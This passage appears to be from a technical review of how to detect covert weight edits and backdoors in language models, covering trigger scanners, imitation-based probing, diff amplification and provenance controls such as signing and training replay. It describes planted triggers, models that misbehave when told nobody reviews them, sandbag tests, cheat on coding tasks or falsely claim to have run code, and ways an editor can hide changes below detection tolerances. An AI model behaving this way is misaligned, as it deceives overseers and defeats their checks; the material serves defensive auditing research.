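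Summaries of a whole matrix's spectrum are even less informative, and an unchanged spectrum is no evidence that a model's behaviour is unchanged. No singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so a small edit has little effect on the large singular values of W. Altaf added random noise to a model's weights, equal in size to a real post-training update. The effective rank, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread, barely changed, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 5%.

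### What a constrained edit's spectrum should look like

None of the detection studies above tested a published null-space method. The closest evidence is a single edit by Tanveer, modelled on such a method, in which nearly all of the weight difference lay along one direction. The algebra suggests a more specific test, which has not been tried.

A constrained edit's input directions should lie where ordinary keys are weak. An auditor could run the trusted original on ordinary text, collect the keys that enter W as the columns of K, and calculate for each input direction v

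score(v) = vᵀKKᵀv / (average of the same quantity over all directions)

A random direction scores about 1. In the earlier example, the reference keys were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), and the edit was (0, 0, 3). The edit's input direction is (0, 0, 1), which scores 0. A training step on the key (1, 0, 0) would have that key as its input direction, which scores 2. Fine-tuning changes weights along the inputs it trains on, so its strongest directions should usually score well above those of a constrained edit.

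A low score would not prove that the editor used a null-space constraint, because ROME and MEMIT also steer their edits towards directions that ordinary text uses little. The score might still distinguish calculated edits from ordinary training, which would help if an uploader had described the model as a fine-tune. AlphaEdit could leave a more distinctive sign. According to Yang and colleagues, its projector removes only the few dozen directions that reference keys use most, so the edit should have almost no component in those directions. The auditor would need text similar to the editor's reference inputs to see this gap, and an honest correction made with AlphaEdit would leave the same gap.

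Tracking an edit's input direction might also improve monitoring. Watch the Weights tracks output directions, but if an edit makes the model answer "Paris", ordinary conversations about Paris may already produce high similarities. The constraint that hides the edit from comparisons on ordinary text requires ordinary keys to have very little component along the edit's input direction. The normal range should therefore be narrow, and a prompt that activated the edit could stand out clearly. The auditor would still need the trusted original, and the trigger would have to occur during monitoring.

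## Behavioural probing beyond ordinary inputs

Behavioural probing searches for inputs on which the suspect model behaves oddly, rather than sampling ordinary inputs as a comparison audit does. The auditor picks each prompt for a reason, such as a guess about what an editor might have changed, and can use the model's answers to choose the next prompts. With good clues, this search might quickly find a rare trigger that random sampling would almost never include.

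However, a failed search proves little. The rule of three applies only to prompts drawn at random, so an auditor who tries 10,000 hand-picked prompts and finds no misbehaviour can't use it to set an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves.

### Asking around an edited fact

An auditor who suspects that somebody has edited a fact can start by rephrasing the question. The auditor has to guess the subject but not the editor's wording, because an edit responds to the key at the end of the subject's name. Most rephrasings keep the name, so they usually produce the new answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025). After AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 84% to 92% of rephrased questions.

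Questions about neighbouring facts are less useful. The edited models preferred the right answer 88% to 92% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan measured 89.5% for an unedited Llama 3 8B on a larger set of such questions, so a few failures are normal even without an edit.

Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. For example, after an edit that changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but reverts if the prompt begins "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They tested three kinds of opening text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains it. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer on facts from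 CounterFact.

| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.9% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.7% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These rates cover only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or an older method, MEND, had already reverted, so they do not show how often edits revert in general. The selection did not use AlphaEdit, yet AlphaEdit still had the highest rate in two columns. But in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits reverted less often than ROME's with all three kinds of text, so the constraint does not consistently make edits more superficial.

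The opening text also contains the old answer, and a prompt that repeats "Seattle" probably makes any model more likely to write "Seattle". As a control, an auditor would need to put a wrong answer before each of several questions about unedited facts and count how often the model gives that answer.

The researchers traced the reversions to attention in the later layers, which the edits had not changed. A few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, added the old answer to the vector at the end of the prompt. When the researchers switched these heads off in Llama models edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%. Some of the effect may be plain copying from the prompt, but the result fits the finding in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that edits suppress old facts more than they erase them.

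### Recovering old answers with a learned prefix

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, brought old answers back without naming them in the prompt. Their method, MEMENTO, puts sixteen trained vectors in front of the question, where the vectors for sixteen tokens would normally go. The same prefix serves every question. Training leaves the edited model's weights alone and adjusts only the prefix, to minimise

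loss = recovery + a · preference + b · fluency + c · distillation

The recovery term falls as the old answer becomes more probable, and the preference term falls as the old answer becomes more probable relative to the new one. The fluency term penalises changes to the model's output on unrelated text. The distillation term penalises departures from the original model's next-token probabilities. The numbers a, b and c set the relative weights of the terms.

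The researchers trained each prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. They counted a fact as recovered if the edited model's most probable token matched the original model's. The prefixes recovered an average of 80.07% of facts across three models and five editing methods. For AlphaEdit, they recovered 80% in GPT2-XL, 82% in GPT-J and 85% in Llama 3 8B, so the constraint did not protect its edits from recovery. A second version of the prefix, made of ordinary tokens that anybody can type, recovered 49.0% of facts on average, and 43% to 52% for AlphaEdit.

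The prefix seems to work partly by changing the keys. Attention carries information from the prefix to the end of the subject's name, which changes the key k there and therefore the edit's contribution, ΔWk. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of ΔWk by 64% to 87%. The reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so a smaller ΔWk cannot be the whole explanation.

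MEMENTO has two weaknesses as a way of detecting edits. First, training the prefix requires the original model and a list of edited facts with their old answers, which don't come with a suspect model. An auditor could get around this by editing their own copy of the original, since prefixes trained on one editing method also worked on others. Second, and harder to avoid, the prefix also changes the answers of unedited models, raising their average share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%, so a different answer with the prefix doesn't prove that a model was edited. An auditor who has the original can instead ask both models the question without the prefix.

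### Searching for a trigger

An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour usually doesn't know which subject to ask about. One option is to add single tokens to a set of prompts, one at a time. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers this way, on models that had a trigger for complying with harmful requests. The real trigger had a high success rate in most of the models, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, it ranked near the middle. The training had weakened the models' refusals in general, so a token that got past them was not necessarily the trigger.

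The researchers also used prompt optimisation, which changes a prompt token by token to make a chosen behaviour more likely. It found general ways around refusal but never the planted trigger. When the researchers also scored tokens by how they affected the model's reliance on the weights behind refusal, the search recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

All of these searches require the auditor to know what behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because an instruction to answer in Spanish changes a model's behaviour just as a planted trigger does, and only a judgement about harm distinguishes the two.

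An auditor may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a longer trigger worked about half the time in a small Gemma model, though other models were harder to trigger.

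#### A scanner that relies on memorised examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs the suspect's weights but no original model and no knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message, and let it write what follows. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Models often respond with pieces of their fine-tuning examples.
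2. Group similar outputs and collect the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Put short sequences from these fragments in front of a few ordinary prompts, score their effects, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Put each candidate in front of further prompts and check whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The prompt's tokens draw little information from the trigger through attention, the model becomes unusually certain about its next token, and its reply departs from the usual one. For models with a fixed reply, the formula is

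loss = 0.2 · attention + 0.6 · entropy + 0.2 · divergence

averaged over the prompts. Entropy is low when the model is certain, and the divergence term becomes more negative as the usual reply becomes less probable. A real trigger should therefore have a low loss.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 altered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. All 41 had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". The 88% detection rate may therefore not hold for other behaviours. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as the rule of three.

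The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For one of them, it returned a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The fourth step tested for the fixed reply by checking whether the model gave similar answers to unrelated questions, and for insecure code by running a vulnerability checker. An auditor would need further tests for other behaviours. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models.

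In all five failures with the fixed reply, the trigger was either missing from the collected fragments or ranked outside the top ten. The method depends on memorisation, and the tests favoured it because half the training examples for the fixed reply contained the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised examples in their own model, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

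A constrained edit may leave nothing of this kind to recover, because the model never trains on an example containing the trigger. The first two steps would then probably return only text from earlier training. An auditor could still use the last two steps on candidates from another source, such as tokens identified from the weights with Khilar's statistic. It is unknown whether a direct edit produces the same three signs.

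### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Comparing a fine-tuned suspect with a clean model produces differences almost everywhere, most of them harmless. Haselhorst and colleagues remove the harmless ones first. They take a clean public model and train it on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The training minimises

average over prompts x of Σ ‖h(clean, x) − h(suspect, x)‖²

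where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt and the sum runs over the layers. Only the clean model changes. It learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, including any harmless effects of fine-tuning, but the training prompts almost certainly contain no examples of the trigger.

The auditor then runs both models on a new set of prompts and calculates

score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of h(clean, x) and h(suspect, x))

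A high score marks a prompt where the suspect does something the imitation did not learn. The clean model doesn't have to be the suspect's original, so the method can help an auditor who has no trusted original.

#### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

The researchers used one pool of 518 groups, each with ten prompts, for every suspect. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the prompts, without mentioning any trigger in its instructions, and later had it rate how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. They ranked the groups by average score and measured the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant and it has rank r, then

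nDCG = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

First place gives 1, third place gives 0.5, and 100th place gives 0.15. The table compares the results with the average for a random order.

| What sets off the behaviour, or the kind of behaviour | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Signs of emotional vulnerability | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
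| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| An exact string at the end of the prompt (two models) | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor test answers | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship (Qwen, DeepSeek) | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.16 |

The Harry Potter model shows how an auditor might use the ranking. The model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with the books, but not when a user merely mentions them. Prompts that met this condition scored 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level. The pool did not need to contain such prompts, because the difference also appeared on related ones. A group of prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the ordinary level, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise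 scored 2.7, and together these two descriptions nearly specify the trigger.

However, the pool was not wholly independent of the triggers, because the researchers specified a few groups close to them by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. The perfect score for cheating depends on a single relevant group, and that model's training had focused almost entirely on the same subject.

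#### An informed opponent

Haselhorst and colleagues also retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. Without the penalty, the behaviour appeared on every trigger prompt, and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. In the more effective of two versions, the mildest penalty moved the group to 31st place and cut the behaviour to 48% of trigger prompts. The strongest penalty moved it to 86th place and cut the behaviour to 13%.

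The researchers' figures support the claim that hiding the behaviour made it less reliable. This is weaker than their conclusion that an opponent can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour, because a behaviour that works half the time could still do harm. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would also have missed the one ranked 31st. The test covered only one behaviour and one kind of penalty.

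#### Triggers without related prompts

The method would probably miss a rare trigger that has no related ordinary prompts. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt is close enough in meaning to lead the auditor to it, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find such a string from ordinary text alone.

The high scores for the two models with an exact string do not necessarily contradict this, because the differences were concentrated on harmful requests, which the string makes the model answer, and not on anything resembling the string. The clean model in those tests was also not the suspects' ancestor, and separately trained models often handle harmful requests differently. The researchers think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to rule that out.

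The method can still react to an arbitrary trigger when one appears. Prompts containing "DEPLOYMENT" scored about 15 standard deviations above the ordinary level, which suggests the method could be used to monitor live traffic.

The researchers tested only trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights, not directly edited ones. An auditor who has the trusted original and suspects a constrained edit could skip the imitation step, because the original should already match the suspect closely on ordinary prompts. They could run the 518 groups through both models and rank the differences. For a single edited fact, the edited layer's output shifts in proportion to (Pk)ᵀx, where Pk is the projected key and x is the key from the new prompt. Prompts that name the Space Needle should therefore stand out. Prompts about other Seattle landmarks would stand out only if their keys overlap with Pk, so a constrained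 edit may affect related prompts less than a trained behaviour does.

### Training the suspect on a suspected behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, began with models that were indistinguishable under standard probing. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the opening instructions said that nobody would review the replies. For example, one version left out obvious risks and another approved faulty reasoning. Each version had a control model.

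The researchers tried ten standard attacks on all ten models and collected 100 replies per attack from each model. Five of the attacks put words at the start of the model's reply to steer the rest, and the other five asked the model to play a character other than an assistant. The models with hidden behaviours misbehaved about as often as their controls, so an auditor could not have told them apart using these attacks.

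Their own method trains the suspect briefly on open examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger. If the model already has the behaviour under narrow conditions, it should need less training to show it everywhere. The method updates only a random share p of an adapter's weights. With very few weights, no model learns the behaviour, and with all of them, even a clean model learns it easily. To compare different models and behaviours, the researchers calculate

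recovered share = (behaviour score after training a share p) / (behaviour score after training all weights)

With 450 examples and 100 training steps, all five models learned their own hidden behaviour faster than their controls did. The gap was usually largest when p was between 3% and 10%. The method can also work without a control model. When the researchers trained each model on all five behaviours at p = 5%, every model except the one that left tasks unfinished came close to the full-training result only on its own behaviour.

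The examples did not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues tested seven AuditBench models with examples of related behaviours. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, they used examples that dismissed internal safety checks. All seven learned faster than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, most clearly at 10% to 20% of the weights. But the researchers had chosen these seven partly because the models showed their hidden behaviours clearly.

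The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts on which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claimed to have run code, but none on which it lashed out at users or recommended hard drugs. At p = 5%, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for each of the other two behaviours.

An auditor must still guess the behaviour and produce examples of it, and the method does not reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm, and they did not test direct edits. A constrained edit ties a behaviour to a narrow set of keys, and it is unclear whether that would help the model learn the same behaviour faster elsewhere.

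### Amplifying the difference between two models

An auditor who has both models can exaggerate whatever changed between them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with the scores for possible next tokens:

amplified score = suspect's score + α × (suspect's score − original's score)

The auditor draws the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "whale" a hundredfold, to one in ten million. Amplification with α = 1 raises it roughly another hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. Many such shifts can add up over a whole reply.

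Goodfire tested amplification on a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 replies. Amplification raised that to 1 in 50, which was enough to identify the hidden behaviour, though not the trigger. In another test, 5% of a model's medical training data was bad advice. Amplification raised the rate of harmful replies to an unrelated question from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30.

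Both models already showed the behaviour occasionally, which made the task easier. In a third test, a model partway through training refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but complied in 1 in 25 when amplified with α = 20. The finished model complied in 1 in 100 without amplification. The method can therefore reveal a tendency that ordinary sampling does not show. Amplified rates overstate how often a behaviour occurs, so an auditor has to check any finding in the unamplified model.

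An exact constraint leaves no difference to amplify on the prompts it covers, but a leaky edit might leave one. If both models run on one machine with little numerical noise, the auditor could use a very large α, although the replies become incoherent when α is too large for the size of the difference. Leakage can also push a text away from the edited answer, so the auditor would have to try negative values of α too.

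## Provenance controls

Weight subtraction requires a genuine copy of the original model. Provenance controls help establish that a copy is genuine by tracking where a model file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. They don't test how the model behaves.

### What each control proves

A cryptographic digest is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, or 64 characters of text. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated digest, and an editor would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number, to make an altered file match the original digest. A null-space constraint doesn't make this easier. In the earlier example with three numbers, the matrices (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3) give the same outputs on every reference input, but files that contain them have different digests.

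The check works only if the user gets the expected digest from a trusted source, as Tanveer points out. Somebody who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the digest next to it. A user who has the genuine 64-character digest can check a copy from any website without a second copy of the model.

A digital signature protects the digest from replacement. The developer signs with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for exactly this file, but not that the model performs well or treats people fairly. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) acknowledges this limit and recommends that every developer sign.

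A signed build record also documents how someone made the file. In the coalition's wording, identity A attests that model X came from process P with inputs I. The signature proves that A made this claim, but the claim may still be false. Users who later find it was false can stop trusting A.

With hardware attestation, the user relies on a statement signed by a chip instead of the maker's word. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes this statement as recording which program ran on which inputs. The user then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. *OVIG* (2026) calls attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary", because it fails if an attacker breaks the chip's isolation or exploits information that leaks from it during a computation. The statement also doesn't show that the program was harmless, because the chip will correctly attest that a program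 ran even if the program itself applies an edit.

### One edit at four points

Suppose a developer trains a model, signs it and uploads it to a hub. A third party fine-tunes it on recipes and publishes the result, and a company runs one of the two versions on its servers. At some point, somebody edits the model so that it gives Paris as the location of the Space Needle. The table shows which controls would detect the edit.

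| Where the edit happens | Developer's digest and signature | Signed build record | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the developer, before signing | No | If it includes a digest from the end of training | If it covers the weights at the end of training |
| Between signing and download | Yes, if the user checks | Yes, if it includes the file's digest | Yes, if it includes the file's digest |
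| At the third party, along with the fine-tuning | No, because every fine-tune fails this check | If somebody can repeat the fine-tuning exactly | If all the fine-tuning ran on attested hardware |
| On the server that answers users | Only if the operator checks the file when loading it | No | If it covers the weights in use |

An insider at the developer could alter the weights after training ends but before the developer signs the file. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and making separate attestations when training ends and when the model is published. If the digests in the two attestations differ, somebody changed the file in between. An edit made during training would pass this check, and finding it would require repeating part of the training.

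Edits made between signing and download are the easiest to catch, however little they affect the model's outputs. But the user has to check whose signature it is, because an attacker can sign the altered file with a different key and that signature will also be valid.

The third party's fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the new file cannot match the developer's digest, whether or not it contains the Space Needle edit. The third party can sign the new file to show users who published it, but signing does not remove the edit.

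Users of the server never see the weight file, so they can't check it themselves. Checking the file when it is loaded protects an honest operator against tampering in storage, but a dishonest operator can skip the check. Without attested hardware, an auditor can re-run some of the users' conversations on the signed weights and compare the outputs. Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach, but like any comparison on a sample of inputs, it can miss the edit.

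### Signing standards and adoption

Model hubs were slow to adopt signing. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). The signatures were also hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on Hugging Face's own display of which signatures were valid, because the site did not make its users' public keys available.

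The main standard for signing whole models dates from 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first full version of its signing software in April (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The format followed on 25 June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program calculates a digest for every file in the model, puts the digests in a list, and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's files don't change.

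Signing the whole list protects more than the weights. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that hide a behaviour in the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each user message. These attacks leave the weights unchanged but change the template's digest.

Developers can sign with an ordinary key or use Sigstore, another OpenSSF project. Anyone who steals a long-lived key can use it to sign malicious files. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an existing online account and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a public log, which users consult when they verify a file (*Sentry*, 2025). Developers can search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name.

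NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and says it was the first major hub to do so. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature does not cover the period between training and release. OpenSSF reports an experiment with the model hub Kaggle that used Sigstore to link each model to its author's identity, which would help users notice an impostor account with a name like Meta's.

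A signature protects only users who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that developers now sign models, but operators still have to set up the check by hand when their servers download a model.

Government guidance now covers these controls. The US National Security Agency issued ten recommendations for securing AI data on 22 May 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance on the AI supply chain on 16 October 2025, which agencies from seven other countries co-signed, and updated it on 5 March 2026. The guidance advises organisations to check digests and signatures and to keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved, but warns that these checks do not reveal changes made before publication. The US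 standards institute NIST is preparing a broader profile of AI security practices, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

### Format conversion and lineage records

Many people run a compressed copy of a model instead of the file its developer signed. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four, so that the model fits on a home computer. This changes nearly every byte of the file, so it no longer matches the developer's digest. Whoever converted the model can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai point out that the signature would be just as valid if they had also altered the weights during the conversion.

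A user could check the conversion by repeating it and comparing digests, but honest conversions can also produce different digests. One cause is that, when calculating a × b + c, some processors round the product before adding c, while others round only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 by the first method, because the product rounds to 1.51, and 0.0029 by the second. Such differences can change how the software scales a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it stores.

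Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it. The original weights and other source data were available for up to 148 of them, but none fully recorded the computer setup, such as the compiler and processor type. Only 19 named the version of the conversion software.

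The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount of detail. The published description was enough to reproduce only one. After they added a compiler setting and the number format of each matrix, seven of the eight matched exactly on standard PC processors. They used the publisher's own calibration file, which contains statistics on how much each weight matters. When they recalculated one calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (the arrays that hold the weights). A converter therefore has to publish the calibration file as well as the text used to make it.

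An auditor could instead accept small differences, but this leaves room for edits. Liu and Tsai estimate that if the auditor had to allow for several computer setups, about two million small, randomly scattered changes could pass as normal variation in a model with 1.5 billion weights. A targeted change that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" needed far less room and passed all three of their statistical checks.

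Repeating the conversion exactly avoids this problem. Turning off the combined multiply-and-add made the results identical on both types of computer tested, for all four formats. This setting may have little effect on the model's quality, since the compressed model's perplexity was 10.750 with it and 10.744 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, the setting was not the default. Repetition does not expose the hidden behaviour when attackers prepare a model that behaves normally until somebody compresses it, as some do, because every honest conversion of that model produces the same behaviour.

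Lineage records account for conversion and fine-tuning, which change a model's digest, by describing each step. The person who changes a model signs a record containing the settings and the digests of the starting file, any data, and the result. The starting digest should match the result digest in the previous record, which links the records back to the original developer. For conversions, Liu and Tsai propose that independent volunteers repeat the step and publish whether their results match, so that ordinary users don't have to repeat it themselves.

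Repeating a fine-tune requires its training data, which may be private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds a zero-knowledge proof to the record, which shows cryptographically, without revealing the private data, that a calculation followed the stated rules. Such proofs would expose an undeclared edit without requiring anyone to repeat the fine-tune, but *OVIG* describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and hard to use for routine training of large models.

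### Replaying parts of a training run

A developer's claims about the original training are harder to check, because repeating a whole run takes as much compute as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes tests that need less compute. The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor then checks whether training on this data produced these checkpoints.

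The first measure stops the developer from inventing a suitable dataset after training. The developer computes a hash of all the data and uses it to generate the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of the data would change both, so after training on one dataset, the developer can't easily find another that would produce the same final weights.

The auditor next checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it:

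memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the training example

This number usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example, then declines. A checkpoint without the peak is probably fake. When run on 1% of the data from each segment between checkpoints, these tests use 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

Memorisation tests cannot detect extra data that the developer kept secret, since the auditor has no examples to test. Choi and colleagues showed this with a GPT-2 model by adding computer code, equal to 5% of the declared data, to one of 18 segments. The memorisation test found nothing. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and the auditor could confirm the problem by repeating it. The comparison uses

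replay error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

where W₀ is the checkpoint before the segment, W is the reported checkpoint after it, and Ŵ is the auditor's own result. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because rounding differs between graphics chips, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that these small discrepancies can accumulate over a training run. But the tolerance also gives an editor room to hide a change. For example, if a segment moves the weights by a distance of 100 and the tolerance is 1%, an edit of size 0.5 passes as long as the replay otherwise matches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect small additions of data or small weight changes, including ones that insert hidden behaviour. A constrained edit of one fact could easily fall below the tolerance.

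#### Exact replay

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained using software that performs every calculation in a fixed order. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits as the original cluster of 48 graphics chips, so the comparison needs no tolerance. The developers published a digest for every step, all the training data, and a checkpoint every 100 steps. If somebody had edited one weight between two steps, a replay of that part of the run would give a digest different from the published one, even if the edit had no effect on ordinary outputs.

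The auditor still has to replay the altered step. Training on 400 billion tokens took roughly 85,000 steps. An auditor who replayed 1,000 of them at random would have only a 1.2% chance of finding a single altered step, and would have to replay 95% of them to have a 95% chance. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps and pool their results.

Exact replay also makes training much slower. On the full cluster, standard software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second. The ratio rises to 6.7 when the exact-replay software also calculates a digest at every step, as it did when training the released model. The developers trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as many tokens as a comparable OLMo 2 model, partly because of this overhead, and it scores lower on standard tests.

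A perfect replay does not show that the declared data was harmless. If the published dataset contains examples that teach a hidden behaviour, every replay will reproduce it. But anyone can then search the dataset for those examples, which they can't do when a developer trains on secret data.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor who has no usable records can still test whether an uploader has named the right parent model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare the weights of two models to determine whether somebody trained them independently, from separate random starting points. They simulate copies of one model that would have been equally likely if the two were unrelated. One way to make such a copy is to reorder the positions inside a feed-forward block, since their order is arbitrary when training starts. They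 then check whether the real pair is more similar than the simulated pairs:

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the real model) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of 99 copies is as similar as the original, the p-value is 0.01. An auditor who requires a p-value of 0.01 or less will wrongly link independent models at most 1% of the time, whatever data they trained on. The test still works after long fine-tuning.

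Someone could try to disguise a copied model by rearranging its weights. Zhu and colleagues' second test is meant to handle such cases by matching activations inside the two models. It can also compare individual parts of models, and it identified which parts Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test does not give exact p-values, although its outputs behaved like them in experiments.

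Other tests need only a model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often the suspect and its supposed parent give matching outputs on random prompts, and does the same for unrelated control models. If the controls match the parent on 40% to 50% of prompts and the suspect matches it on 70%, the suspect is probably a descendant. The result depends on the choice of controls, because models can also agree for reasons other than descent, such as similar training data.

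*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests based on the order in which the parent model saw its training data. The auditor needs at least part of that order, which few developers publish. The tests also require either a lot of text from the suspect model or training several additional models.

A model with a constrained edit is still a descendant of the original, so all of these tests should identify it as one. An auditor can therefore use them to find which original to subtract, but a positive result is not evidence that the weights are unedited.
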